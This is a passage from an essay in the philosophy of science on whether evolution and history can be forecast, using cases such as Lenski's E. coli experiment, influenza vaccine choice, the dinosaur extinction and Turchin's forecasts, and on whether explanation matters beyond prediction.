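In 1988 Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from one ancestor, in identical flasks with a little glucose. Every day researchers move a hundredth of each population into fresh liquid, where it grows for between six and seven generations. They freeze samples every 500 generations, so they can revive an ancestor and make it compete with its descendants. The experiment has now run for more than 75,000 generations.

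Many changes happened in parallel. Winther reports that all 12 populations evolved larger cells and lost the ability to feed on ribose, another sugar. If cell size had drifted, with increases and decreases equally likely, the chance of 12 increases would be (½)¹², or 1 in 4,096. Selection for larger cells would make the same result nearly certain, so the likelihood ratio favours selection by about 4,000 to 1.

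Winther goes further and says that a lack of parallel change would have refuted the theory. It would not have, because the populations could have acquired different useful mutations first. Selection is also only part of the reason the bacteria lost the ability to use ribose. Vaughn Cooper, Lenski and colleagues found in 2001 that the loss gave the bacteria an advantage of only 1 or 2 per cent, but that the mutation causing it was extremely frequent, so the populations converged partly because the same mutation kept occurring.

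Fitness was more forecastable than anyone had a right to expect. In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski compared two curves for how it rises. One levels off at a maximum. The other is a power law,

w = (bt + 1)ᵃ,

where w is fitness relative to the ancestor, t is the number of generations, and a and b are constants. It rises ever more slowly but has no limit. With illustrative values of b = 0.005 and a = 0.1, fitness reaches 1.39 after 5,000 generations, 1.59 after 20,000 and 1.74 after 50,000. When the researchers fitted both curves only to the first 20,000 generations, the power law closely matched the next 30,000, while the other curve came out too low.

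Those later measurements already existed, so predicting them was a test on use-novel data rather than a forecast. In 2015 Lenski and colleagues ran more than 1,100 new competitions extending to generation 60,000, and the power law again did better. They could therefore predict how fast the bacteria would improve in a constant environment without knowing which mutations would come next.

Nobody forecast that one population in the same flasks would begin to eat citrate. The liquid had always contained it, but *E. coli* normally cannot eat citrate when oxygen is present. The change came after about 31,500 generations, and the population's numbers rose sharply. None of the other 11 populations has begun to eat citrate.

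Zachary Blount used the frozen samples to test whether that population had evolved the ability by luck or because its history had prepared it. He restarted the population from many earlier points, in about 3,200 cultures. Seventeen evolved the ability again, none of them from the ancestor or from a sample older than generation 20,000. Some earlier mutation had evidently made the later one possible or useful, much as early draws from Pólya's urn change the odds of later ones. Beatty's two readings of Gould both hold on this small scale, since identical populations came to differ and what could happen later depended on what had happened earlier.

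How rarely *E. coli* evolves the ability to eat citrate depends on the conditions, though. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues gave the bacteria long periods with citrate and almost nothing else to eat. They obtained dozens of citrate-eating strains within 100 generations, and some within 12. To forecast the change, a biologist would have had to know how strongly the environment in the flask favored it.

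### Stripes that come and go

Patrik Nosil and colleagues have tried to forecast evolution in the wild, where conditions are more complex than in a laboratory flask. They study *Timema cristinae*, a wingless stick insect from the scrub of southern California. Some of these insects are green and others dark, and some of the green ones have a white stripe along the back. The stripe hides them on shrubs with narrow leaves but makes them easier to see on shrubs with broad ones.

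A 2018 study of Timema stick insects, based on 25 years of field records, found that changes in the frequency of stripes were highly predictable (r² = 0.86), while changes in colour were hardly predictable (r² = 0.14). Stripes are predictable because the rarer pattern survives better, probably because birds learn to look for the more common one, so a year with many striped insects is followed by a year with fewer. The balance between green and dark insects depends on several pressures, including the weather, so forecasting it would have required forecasting the weather first.

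In 2024 they extended the work to ten populations, each with at least a decade of records, and found the same rise and fall of stripes in every one. A field experiment confirmed that rarity was an advantage. But over longer periods, the origin of new colour forms depended on which large rearrangements of DNA had happened to occur. The results therefore support Gould's critics over decades, while selection works on variants that already exist, but give Gould more support over the periods in which new variants have to appear.

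### Next season's virus

Forecasts of evolution matter most to the people who choose vaccines. Each February, the World Health Organization recommends influenza strains for the vaccines that people in the northern hemisphere will receive from the autumn, because manufacturers need the months between to make them.

Forecasters can use the arithmetic behind the 94 generations to predict a few weeks ahead. If the odds that an infection is a new coronavirus variant double every week, the variant grows from 1 per cent of infections to half in between six and seven weeks. In 2024, Eslam Abousamra, Marlin Figgins and Trevor Bedford tested models of this type on the variants of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, that spread in 2022. In countries that sequenced plenty of samples, the simplest model's forecasts for 30 days ahead had a median error of about 0.6 percentage points and an average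 error of about 6. Most forecasts were easy, often because a variant was nearly absent or nearly universal, but a minority were badly wrong and raised the average.

Over longer periods, a variant's advantage changes. The variant spreads because few people are immune to it, and its spread makes more people immune. This is a harder form of Scriven's problem than a change in the weather, because the organism alters its own environment. In 2021 Pierre Barrat-Charlaix and colleagues studied which of the mutations becoming more common in seasonal influenza went on to take over. The best guide was how common each mutation already was, as it would be if selection played no part. But in simulated viruses under steady selection, a rising mutation tended to keep rising.

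In February 2025 the World Health Organization chose the H3N2 component of the influenza vaccine for the winter of 2025–26. Over the following months a new branch of H3N2 called subclade K spread. It had seven changes in the surface protein that antibodies attack, and by December it made up the large majority of H3N2 viruses sequenced in Europe and the United States. The vaccine was a poorer match for this branch but still gave some protection. Early British estimates put its effectiveness against hospital attendance at 70 to 75 per cent in children and 30 to 40 per cent in adults.

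Better methods may narrow the gap. In August 2025 Wenxian Shi, Regina Barzilay and colleagues published VaxSeer, a machine-learning system that forecasts which influenza strains will dominate and how well each candidate vaccine would match them. Tested on ten past seasons, it chose a better-matching H3N2 strain than the World Health Organization in nine. The match was calculated, and the tests did not measure how many people fell ill.

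No growth model can include a variant that nobody has sampled. When Omicron appeared in November 2021, Delta caused nearly all infections, but Omicron descended from a different branch of the virus that had gone almost undetected for more than a year. Its N501Y mutation had already evolved separately in the Alpha, Beta and Gamma variants, so biologists could reasonably have forecast that mutation, but not the branch in which it would next succeed. Similarly, the first known sample of BA.3.2 was collected in South Africa in November 2024, although its nearest relatives had nearly died out in 2022. It had more than 50 new changes in its spike protein, and by late 2025 it was spreading in Australia and parts of Europe.

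## How claims about the past are tested, and whether history can be forecast

The palaeontologists who found *Tiktaalik* knew what kind of animal they were looking for. Cleland (2011) argues in *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science* that scientists who study the past usually work differently. They start with puzzling traces, which are present-day effects of past events, and think of several events that could have caused them. Then they look for what Cleland calls a smoking gun, a further trace that one explanation accounts for much better than the others. She thinks that these scientists accept a claim because it explains all the known traces better than its rivals do, and that predictions matter much less to them than to experimenters.

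### What killed the dinosaurs

Her main example is the extinction 66 million years ago, when about three-quarters of all species died out, including every dinosaur except the birds. Before 1980 palaeontologists took many explanations seriously, among them an epidemic, climate change, a nearby exploding star, volcanic eruptions and a meteorite. They had no strong evidence for any of these, and most suspected that nobody would ever know the cause.

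A thin layer of clay found worldwide marks the time of the extinction. The geologist Walter Alvarez wanted to know how long it had taken to form. His father, the physicist Luis Alvarez, suggested measuring its iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust because most of it sank towards the core when the planet formed. Meteorite dust delivers iridium at a steady rate, so the amount in the clay should show how long the layer took to build up. They found about 30 times as much iridium as in the limestone above and below it, far too much to have come from ordinary dust.

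An epidemic would not have left iridium, but a large meteorite could have, and so could volcanoes, which bring up material from deep in the Earth. Enormous eruptions were under way in India at about the right time. In 1984 geologists reported quartz grains in the clay with crossed sets of parallel fractures. Quartz fractures this way only under enormous pressure, and such grains had been found only at meteorite craters and nuclear test sites. The iridium and the shocked quartz convinced most scientists that a meteorite 10 to 15 kilometres wide had struck the Earth.

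It was still possible that the dinosaurs were already dying out before the impact. Peter Ward studied the ammonites, shelled relatives of the squid that vanished in the same extinction. If the impact killed them, their fossils should continue up to the clay and then stop. On the Spanish coast of the Bay of Biscay, the highest ammonite he could find was 10 metres below the clay, so he concluded that they had died out thousands of years earlier. Later he searched a short distance up the coast in France and found plenty of ammonites right up to the clay.

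Cleland suggests that the ammonites in Spain had suffered a local crisis. Chance could also have produced the gap, because fossils are scarce. If a collector finds an average of one ammonite per 5 metres of rock, at random heights, the chance of finding none in the last 10 metres is e⁻², or about one in seven, even if the animals lived until the day of the impact. Philip Signor and Jere Lipps pointed out in 1982 that sudden extinctions can look gradual in the fossil record for this reason.

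Plants supplied more evidence. Pollen from flowering plants is abundant up to the clay and then disappears, and fern spores are abundant above the clay. Ferns are among the first plants to return to devastated ground, as botanists saw after Mount St Helens erupted in 1980.

Geologists eventually identified a crater of the right age, roughly 200 kilometres across, at Chicxulub on the coast of Mexico. Cleland argues that this discovery was not decisive. A crater in one place would not have persuaded people that an impact had worldwide effects, whereas the iridium and the quartz came from all over the world. Finding no crater would not have been strong evidence against an impact either, because ocean covers most of the Earth and the sea floor slowly sinks back into the mantle, taking its craters with it.

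She is right about what convinced people first, but prediction played a larger part in the search for the crater than she allows. In 1990 Alan Hildebrand and William Boynton reported that the debris layer in Haiti was about half a metre thick, some 25 times thicker than at any other known site. They inferred that the meteorite had struck within about 1,000 kilometres of there. They favoured the wrong spot, on the Caribbean sea floor, but the following year Hildebrand and others identified the buried crater at Chicxulub, in the region the debris had indicated.

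The crater has since made other tests possible. In 2013 Paul Renne and colleagues dated the impact and the extinction to within 32,000 years of each other. In 2021 Steven Goderis and colleagues reported an iridium layer inside the crater. In 2024 Mario Fischer-Gödde and colleagues found that the ruthenium in the clay matches the composition of asteroids that formed beyond Jupiter, a match that eruptions on Earth cannot explain.

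Researchers agree less about how much the Indian eruptions contributed. Pincelli Hull and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the volcanoes had released most of their climate-changing gas well before the impact. In 2023 Alexander Cox and Brenhin Keller reported that volcanic gases could account for much of the recorded change in climate and ocean chemistry. Their result concerns the cause of the extinction and does not cast doubt on the impact.

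### Why the past leaves so much evidence

Cleland's reason for trusting this method comes from the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis (1979) imagined that President Nixon had pressed the button to launch nuclear missiles, but the signal vanished before it reached the missiles. Nixon's fingerprint would still be on the button, and his tape recorder would have captured the click. The wire would be slightly warmer, and light carrying the image of his finger would be travelling into space. Lewis thought many separate combinations of such traces would each be enough, given the laws of nature, to establish that Nixon had pressed the button.

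An event usually leaves many traces, any of which is enough to infer that it happened, but it seldom has more than one sufficient cause. One exception is a death caused by two bullets piercing the heart at once. Lewis called this difference the asymmetry of overdetermination. For example, when a stone falls into a pond, any small stretch of the spreading ripple is enough to work out where it fell. The laws of physics would also allow ripples to start at the banks and close in on a single point, but nobody sees this happen.

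Cleland applies the idea to volcanoes. Geologists need only a fraction of the ash, lava and other debris to infer that Yellowstone erupted 2.1 million years ago. They cannot predict when Vesuvius will next erupt, because rising magma is only one of many conditions that an eruption requires. The same asymmetry supports a rule that she thinks historical scientists follow, which is that if traces unlikely to occur together do occur together, one event probably caused them all.

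The philosopher Elliott Sober objects that separate causes often produce matching results. Bread prices in Britain and the sea level in Venice have both risen over the past two centuries, for largely unrelated reasons. Cleland replies that this coincidence is not unlikely, since many things rise over two centuries. The presence of the same metal and the same damaged quartz in one thin layer around the world is much harder to attribute to chance.

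Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, shows that Lewis's claim is too strong. In his example, Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00. By 8:05 the egg is cooked, Gretta remembers cracking it, and a neighbour has a video. If the laws are Newton's, the exact state of every particle at 8:05 determines the past as well as the future. When we calculate backwards from that state, the egg uncooks and jumps into its shell, but only because countless molecules in the pan and the air push in exactly the right way.

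If we move a few of the pan's molecules very slightly before calculating backwards, the coordination fails, and the calculation gives a past in which nobody cracked the egg. It began as a puddle of rotten slime in the pan and gradually became fresh. Gretta's memory and the neighbour's video still exist at 8:05, but both are false. The traces and the laws together therefore do not guarantee that the event happened.

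The laws do not even make the slime improbable. By physicists' usual way of counting, nearly all the arrangements of particles that would look like Gretta's kitchen at 8:05 have such strange pasts. The philosopher David Albert and others rule out these pasts by assuming that the universe began in a highly ordered state. *Fried Eggs, Thermodynamics, and the Special Sciences* (2011) defends Lewis differently, by giving weight to the second law of thermodynamics, according to which disorder tends to increase.

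Cleland needs a weaker claim than Lewis's, because a geologist only has to show that an eruption very probably happened. She also cites the second law of thermodynamics and the outward spread of waves as evidence for the asymmetry. Elga's argument is a good reason to change the philosophical account of why traces are reliable, but it gives geologists no reason to doubt that a layer of ash is evidence of an eruption.

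### Lost traces and predictions in disguise

The philosopher Derek Turner raised a more practical objection, that natural processes destroy so much evidence that the asymmetry is little help. His example was the colour of dinosaurs, which he thought nobody would ever know. In 2008 Jakob Vinther and colleagues identified grains of pigment in a fossil feather from a bird that lived in the time of the dinosaurs. In 2010 another team used such grains to infer that *Sinosauropteryx*, a small feathered dinosaur, had a striped tail. Turner accepted that he had chosen a bad example. Some traces are gone, but people are poor judges of which ones, partly because new instruments may detect traces that current ones cannot.

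Turner (2013), in *Historical geology*, also argues that Cleland defines prediction too narrowly, counting only what follows logically from a claim and the background knowledge. By that standard nobody could have predicted the iridium, because some meteorites contain very little of it and geological processes might have scattered it. Turner suggests that a claim predicts an observation if it makes that observation more probable than a rival claim does.

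Suppose an impact big enough to kill the dinosaurs would leave a detectable iridium layer half the time, and that if an epidemic killed them instead, the chance of such a layer forming at the same time is one in a thousand. Finding the layer would then multiply the odds of an impact over an epidemic by the likelihood ratio, 0.5 ÷ 0.001, or 500. Finding no layer would only about halve those odds, because the ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.999.

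These numbers are invented, but they explain why, as Cleland noticed, scientists rarely abandon a claim about the past because a prediction failed. Her example is an even larger extinction about 250 million years ago, which some researchers still attributed to an impact although nobody had found an iridium layer. Most researchers now blame eruptions in Siberia, mainly because the evidence for those is much better.

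Cleland is right that Ward's French ammonites would have been just as significant if he had found them by accident, and most philosophers who value prediction would agree. But this does not show that predictions are unimportant. The Alvarezes found the iridium by accident, then reasoned that if it had come from an exploding star, the clay should also contain plutonium-244. They looked for it and found none. The prediction was not a forecast, but its failure helped to eliminate the exploding star as a rival explanation.

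Jeffares (2008) argues in *Testing times* that people who reason about the past depend on regularities they can test in the present. Archaeologists, for example, have compared the marks dogs leave when they gnaw bones with those left by primitive butchering tools. Cleland replies that historical scientists borrow such regularities and are not trying to establish them. She adds that the regularities become less reliable with time, since the marks on a bone wear away. Both points are fair, but a conclusion about the past is only as secure as the regularities it depends on. The fern spores would be much weaker evidence of devastation if botanists had not seen ferns colonise ruined ground.

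### Snowball Earth

Cleland and Turner both discuss a case in which a prediction about the deep past clearly failed. Some rocks between about 720 and 635 million years old contain debris from glaciers, although they formed near the equator. Geologists can work out the latitude because some minerals line up with the Earth's magnetic field as a rock forms. The angle I at which the field dips into the ground is related to the latitude λ by

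tan I = 2 tan λ,

so a rock whose magnetism dips at 20 degrees formed about 10 degrees from the equator. If there were glaciers at sea level in the tropics, the rest of the planet was probably frozen too. Some geologists proposed that ice had covered the whole Earth, or nearly all of it, for millions of years at a time.

A frozen ocean would supply very little snow, so some researchers reasoned that glaciers would stop moving and no sediment would form for long periods. In 2002 J. Leather and colleagues looked for such a gap in northern Oman. They found bands of glacial debris separated by layers of sediment that had built up fairly quickly.

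Turner cited this as a rare case of scientists rejecting a claim about the past because a new prediction had failed. Cleland answers that they did not reject it. The prediction relied on climate models with many uncertain assumptions, for instance about carbon dioxide and the thickness of the ice, and later geological processes can mix up the layers at a single site. Experimenters can control for a doubtful auxiliary assumption and run the test again, but geologists cannot repeat a global glaciation.

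Later research supports her account of what the scientists did. In 2015 Douglas Benn and colleagues calculated that slow changes in the Earth's orbit would have made the ice sheets advance and retreat even while the ocean was frozen, leaving layered deposits. Other teams have dated the first freeze and found that it lasted more than 50 million years. But the failed prediction was still useful, because it counted against the idea that the water cycle had stopped completely. As with Uranus, the mistake seems to have been in an auxiliary assumption.

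### More than one way to study the past

The philosopher Adrian Currie is more optimistic than Turner, partly because he thinks scientists do not have to wait for a smoking gun. His example, in 2015, was *Thylacoleo*, an extinct Australian marsupial with blade-like cheek teeth. Palaeontologists had long disagreed about whether it ate meat, and its teeth are not quite like those of any living animal. Researchers compared its skeleton with those of living animals, examined its teeth and modelled its jaws. Stephen Wroe and colleagues estimated in 2005 that a 100-kilogram *Thylacoleo* could bite about as hard as a 250-kilogram lion. None of these methods is conclusive, but they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

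Turner also points out that palaeontologists can see some patterns only by comparing large numbers of fossils. One is the Lilliput effect, the tendency of animals to be smaller just after a mass extinction than before it.

Currie (2020), in *Stepping Forwards by Looking Back*, argues that how much scientists can learn about the past depends on how people collect and look after data, as well as on how much nature has destroyed. *Sinosauropteryx* fits this view, since palaeontologists had its fossils for more than a decade before they worked out its colours. Currie's argument means that a lack of evidence today is a poor reason to expect that there will never be any, though it does not show that we can answer every question about the past.

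### Laws in human history

Human history raises the further question of whether people's actions follow laws at all. Hempel thought that historians' explanations assume they do. One of his examples, from 1942, was the farmers who left the Dust Bowl of the American plains for California in the 1930s. The explanation that they left because of drought, and because California seemed to offer a better life, assumes that people tend to move where they can live better. Hempel admitted that this tendency would be hard to state as a precise and well-supported law, so the explanation was only a sketch.

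The philosopher William Dray replied in 1957 with the example of Louis XIV, who died unpopular because his policies had harmed France. The law "rulers who harm their country become unpopular" has many exceptions. A historian can add conditions to exclude them, but will eventually end up with a law about rulers exactly like Louis in exactly his situation, which covers only one case. Dray thought historians explain an action by showing that it made sense given what the person believed and wanted.

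Hempel replied to Dray that showing an action was reasonable doesn't explain why the person did it. The historian must also assume that the person tended to act reasonably, which is a generalisation about behaviour. Hempel is right that historians need generalisations, but, as Dray argued, these are seldom strict enough to deduce what happened. W. B. Gallie concluded in 1959 that historians' explanations seldom yield forecasts, because they usually identify conditions that were necessary for an event but didn't guarantee it.

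Loose generalisations are still enough to test claims about the past. If drought drove the farmers to California, people from the worst-hit counties should have been especially likely to leave and to go there. In a 2018 study, the economists Jason Long and Henry Siu traced individuals between the 1930 and 1940 censuses. People in those counties did move more often than other Americans, but the movers were no more likely to choose California than migrants from elsewhere were. The records therefore support the drought part of the familiar story but count against the California part.

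Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the Past*, want historians to deliberately predict what documents will show before anyone opens them. Their example is Britain's First World War debts to the United States. One historian concluded that the issue had effectively ended in 1940, as Churchill and Roosevelt became close. Archives in both countries have since shown that the debts caused friction for decades, and Britain still has not paid them.

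Some historical predictions can be tested on a schedule. Britain's National Archives withhold many government papers for 20 years, so a historian can publish a prediction now and check it when the files open. Gill and colleagues also propose tournaments in which historians receive the background to newly released documents and predict their contents. Nobody knows yet how well historians would do, and some records will never appear because wars destroyed them or nobody wrote them.

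### Popper's argument against forecasting history

Popper tried to prove that nobody can forecast the course of history. His argument, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict scientifically how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
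4. Therefore there can be no theory of historical development that works as a basis for forecasts, as theories in physics do.
5. Therefore the main aim of "historicists", Popper's word for thinkers such as Marx who looked for the direction of history, is mistaken.

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons calculated that if Britain's use of coal kept growing by 3.5 per cent a year, it would rise from about 84 million tons in 1861 to roughly 2,600 million in 1961 (84 × 1.035¹⁰⁰). He concluded that the growth could not last and that Britain would lose its industrial lead. The growth did end, with output peaking at 287 million tons in 1913, but Britain later turned largely to oil and gas, whose importance he had not foreseen.

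Popper supports the second step by arguing that anyone who could state a future discovery today would already have made it. He thought that a calculating machine, too, could not predict its own results before working them out. This rules out forecasting the content of a discovery, but not forecasting that people will make one. After chemists had found two of Mendeleev's missing elements, they had good reason to expect to find the third.

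The third step follows only for the parts of history that new knowledge greatly changes. The people who will be 60 in 2050 are already alive, so demographers can forecast their number fairly well. Popper accepted this limit, saying that his argument did not rule out conditional predictions in economics and other social sciences, or forecasts of developments that do not depend on new knowledge. His argument is a good one against long-range forecasts of whole societies, but it has little bearing on forecasts of whether unemployment or unrest will rise over the next ten years.

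Such forecasts also have a poor record. Brands writes in *The laws of history* that the predictions of grand theories of history were either plainly wrong or impossibly vague. Gill and colleagues describe tournaments in the 1980s and 1990s that collected nearly 30,000 forecasts from experts on world events. Experts who relied on one big idea did no better than random guessing, and those who drew on many ideas did only modestly better. Risi, Shah and colleagues report in *Predicting History* that many events historians later regard as important attract little attention at the time.

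### Turchin's forecast for 2020

Peter Turchin, who began as a biologist studying animal populations, disagrees with the general pessimism about forecasting history. In a 2010 letter to *Nature*, he wrote that the next decade was likely to bring growing instability to the United States and western Europe. He pointed to stagnating wages, a widening gap between rich and poor, a surplus of graduates with advanced degrees, and rising public debt. He added that American unrest had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so another peak could be due around 2020.

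The theory behind Turchin's model comes largely from the sociologist Jack Goldstone. It attributes unrest to hardship among ordinary people, competition among ambitious people for too few positions of power, and a state that lacks money and public trust. The model multiplies measures of these three pressures, so if each rises by half, total stress rises to 1.5³, or about 3.4, times its earlier level.

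In 2020 Turchin and Andrey Korotayev compared the forecast with counts of demonstrations and riots. They found that both had risen sharply during the 2010s in the United States, Britain and several other western European countries. That summer millions of Americans protested over the police killing of George Floyd, and in January 2021 a crowd stormed the Capitol. A forecast that the 2010s would be as calm as the 2000s would have been much less accurate than Turchin's.

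Critics have several good objections. Three peaks are very little evidence of a cycle, and Turchin's own records show no peak around 1820. The letter gave no figure for how much unrest to expect, so people can disagree about whether 2020 counts as a peak. About 25 people died in American political unrest that year, whereas race riots alone killed hundreds between 1919 and 1921. The pandemic and social media may also have contributed to the unrest, and neither is part of the model. Turchin answers that the theory forecasts the build-up of pressure, not the events that release it.

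The likelihood ratio measures how strongly one success of this kind supports the theory. Suppose that, if the theory were false, a similar rise in unrest would still occur in one decade in three. Even if the theory made the rise certain, the ratio would be only 3. That is some evidence for the theory, and more than most theories of history have, but it is much weaker than the evidence from the 99 correct calls in Maher's example.

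Turchin's *Human unpredictability is overrated* also rejects the claim, similar to Popper's argument, that human creativity makes every detailed theory of history fail. His 2010 forecast is compatible with Popper's argument, because it concerned a broad trend over ten years and did not require him to foresee any discovery. It could still have gone wrong, because a government that believed it might have acted to prevent the unrest.

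Historians who reject Turchin's approach sometimes make forecasts too. Noahpinion's *On the wisdom of the historians* describes how the historian Bret Devereaux used comparisons with past armies to predict that Russian atrocities would harden opposition to the invasion of Ukraine. One successful forecast is weak evidence that a method is reliable, whether it uses analogies or equations. Forecasters using either method could state in advance what would count as failure, make forecasts for many countries and decades, and publish the failed forecasts along with the successful ones.

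## Explanation and understanding as ends in themselves

Historians can explain many past revolutions but have forecast very few. If the purpose of science is prediction, their explanations matter only for the predictions that people can get out of them. Some physicists and philosophers reject this view of science on the strength of a thought experiment, which gives them an argument with two premises:

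1. If prediction were the goal of science, a machine that correctly foretold the result of every experiment would complete science.
2. Such a machine would not complete science.

They conclude that prediction is not the goal.

In Deutsch's version, a visitor from another planet gives us an oracle that can predict the outcome of any experiment but offers no explanations. If engineers describe a spaceship and a test flight, the oracle will tell them how the flight will go, but it won't design the spaceship. If it predicts that the ship will explode on take-off, the engineers still have to work out what might cause the explosion and how to prevent it. Deutsch adds that the physical world is already such an oracle, since it gives the result of any experiment to anyone who performs it. The visitor's machine would save us the trouble and expense of experiments, but we would need theories as much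 as before.

### Designing a spaceship by trial and error

Deutsch slightly understates what the oracle could do, because engineers could use it to search for a design. Suppose a spaceship has 20 features, each with 10 possible settings. If the features don't affect one another, the engineers can ask the oracle about every setting of one feature, keep the best, and move on to the next. They need at most 200 questions and no theory. Natural selection also produces good designs in small steps without understanding anything.

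The method fails when features interact, for example when a bigger fuel tank helps only if the engine and the fins change too. In the worst case the engineers would have to ask about all 10²⁰ designs, which would take about three million years at a million questions a second. Someone who understands why the ship explodes can rule out nearly all of them without asking.

This explains why people with the oracle would still want theories, but it makes understanding a means to building better spaceships. A being that could ask all 10²⁰ questions at once would not need theories as a short cut.

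A defender of prediction can also reject the first premise. Perhaps the goal is to have the predictions people need, not a machine that answers whatever they ask. Engineers want to know which spaceship design will fly, and the oracle can't tell them until they ask about the right one. On this view, finding the right design to ask about is still part of the search for predictions. But if "prediction" includes working out which questions are worth asking, it covers much of what Deutsch means by explanation. Critics who say that historians cannot predict use the word far more narrowly.

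### What Laplace's demon would lack

In 1978 Salmon asked a similar question about a much more powerful predictor, Laplace's demon, an imaginary calculator that can work out the whole past and future. He asked what the demon would gain by also having explanations.

Salmon's answer was knowledge of causes. The demon would need to distinguish processes that carry an influence along from those that only appear to. In his example, a car that scrapes a wall carries the scratch with it, but its shadow, if bent by a post, straightens again on the other side.

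Salmon later called this a "particularly inept way to put the question" in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*. People ask why something happened because they know only part of the story and are puzzled, so the demon, Salmon wrote, "would have no occasion to ask".

He was right to drop the example. The demon knows the laws, so it could find the causes by calculating what would have happened if someone had scratched the car or bent its shadow. It predicts perfectly because it knows everything an explanation would include. Deutsch's oracle is the better test because its users get the results without the laws.

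Salmon's second thoughts suggest that only limited minds want explanations. Those minds can still want explanations for their own sake, just as creatures with ears enjoy music for its own sake even though only they can enjoy it.

After giving up the demon, Salmon listed three ways in which explanations increase understanding. They can reveal the hidden mechanisms behind events, bring what we know under fewer assumptions, or supply a missing fact that removes a puzzle. He added that explanations also have practical value. In 1976 many people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia fell ill, and nobody had a satisfactory explanation until scientists identified a bacterium and found its source. With Deutsch's oracle, the investigators could have asked what would have happened if the guests had eaten different food or slept in different rooms, but they would still have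 had to think of the right thing to ask about.

### What great scientists wanted

Some people argue from history that explanation is the goal of science. Einstein opened his 1905 paper on relativity by objecting to how physicists explained the current produced when a magnet and a coil of wire move towards each other. They could already predict the current, which is the same whichever one moves, but they explained the two cases differently. They thought that a moving magnet created an electric field that pushed the charges in the wire, while a moving coil had only a magnetic force on its charges and no electric field around it. Einstein thought that this difference lay in the theory and not in nature.

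Kepler's case is less clear. He had a circular model that gave the direction of Mars from the Sun to within about 2 arcminutes, but he rejected it because it put Mars at the wrong distance. That error also led to wrong predictions of how far Mars would appear above or below the Sun's path, so rejecting the model was not necessarily a choice of the true orbit over good forecasts.

Defenders of prediction reply that Einstein's and Kepler's theories both led to better predictions, and that scientists expect this of a good explanation. This is true, but it doesn't settle whether Einstein and Kepler wanted explanations for the sake of predictions or the reverse. Einstein, at least, was not bothered by the existing predictions about magnets and coils.

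### The feeling of understanding

Much of the second premise's appeal comes from a sense that the oracle's users would be missing something. Trout, whose argument Douglas borrows, held in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002) that feeling one has understood something is a poor sign of having a good explanation. If the oracle's users would lack only that feeling, they would not be missing much.

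Psychologists have good evidence that the feeling of understanding can mislead. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended, giving different groups different endings. Each group tended to judge that the facts in the passage had made its ending likely. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out how each one worked. Most lowered their ratings after trying.

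But Rozenblit and Keil's volunteers could discover their mistake, because understanding is also an ability, which people can test. The philosopher Henk de Regt has proposed such a test, and *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to nine fields. In his test, scientists find a theory intelligible if they can see its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often.

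A false theory can pass this test, so de Regt also requires explanations to be consistent and fit the observations. The test suits mathematical theories best, and he expects other fields to need different tests. For example, astrophysicists may simulate a black hole tearing a star apart and get light similar to what they observe. They understand the result only if they can also see which of their assumptions produced it.

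Trout's objection is therefore a good reason not to make the feeling of understanding a goal of science, but it doesn't count against the ability as a goal. However, De Regt's test makes the ability harder to separate from prediction, since a person passes it by working out what would happen.

### Knowledge, understanding and progress

Philosophers also study the aims of science by asking what counts as scientific progress. Alexander Bird says that science progresses when an episode ends with more scientific knowledge than it began with. Dellsén, in *Scientific Progress*, says that it progresses when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or predict more of the world.

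Dellsén's main example is Einstein's work on Brownian motion, the ceaseless jittering of tiny grains in a liquid. In 1905 Einstein assumed that heat is the motion of molecules and worked out how far their collisions should push a grain. The typical distance in any one direction after a time t is

√(2Dt),

where D depends on the temperature, the size of the grain, how thick the liquid is, and how many molecules there are in a standard amount of a substance. For a grain a thousandth of a millimetre wide in water, he got about 0.8 thousandths of a millimetre in a second and 6 in a minute.

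Einstein wrote that the motion he had derived from his theory might be the Brownian motion others had reported, but that his information was too imprecise to say. Many physicists still doubted that molecules existed. Dellsén argues that Einstein therefore knew neither that his theory was true nor that the motion was real, but still added to understanding. His result is widely regarded as progress.

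Bird could reply that Einstein gained some knowledge, namely that molecules would explain the motion if both were real. Dellsén answers with one of Bird's own examples. Nicole Oresme, a fourteenth-century scholar, believed that hot goat's blood splits diamonds. If Oresme had invented a false theory that implied this, he would have known that the theory would explain the splitting if the theory were true and the splitting real. But Bird denies that Oresme would have made progress.

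A better defence of Bird uses Dellsén's own distinction between making progress and merely promoting it, as extra funding does. Perhaps Einstein only promoted progress in 1905, by telling experimenters what to measure, and the knowledge came when the physicist Jean Perrin made the measurements a few years later. But this defence awkwardly implies that people who counted the grains of sand on a beach in 1905 would have made more progress that year than Einstein, since Bird accepts that such counting adds slightly to scientific knowledge. Bird also concedes that knowledge which brings understanding is usually more significant, and this is hard to explain unless understanding matters in its own right.

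Both accounts imply that the oracle would leave science unfinished. Bird counts knowing what caused something as knowledge, and the oracle's users would often lack it. But Dellsén's definition does not rank explanation above prediction, since under it a person who can forecast the weather from barometer readings has some understanding of the weather.

*Understanding scientific progress* (Dellsén, 2021) revised the account so that understanding something means grasping an accurate model of what depends on what. Suppose someone pulls a 2-kilogram block 10 centimetres along a table against a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, and lets go. The spring accelerates the block at kx/m, or 100 × 0.1 ÷ 2 = 5 metres per second per second. Friction reduces this by μg, or about 1 metre per second per second if the coefficient of friction, μ, is 0.1. The formula kx/m − μg shows that the block's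 volume makes no difference and that friction reduces the acceleration of heavy and light blocks by the same amount. The oracle could give the acceleration of any block, but its users would have to find these patterns themselves.

On the revised account, progress is also public, because scientists make it when they publish information that enables people to understand more, even if nobody has done so yet.

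### Theories that fit what people can observe

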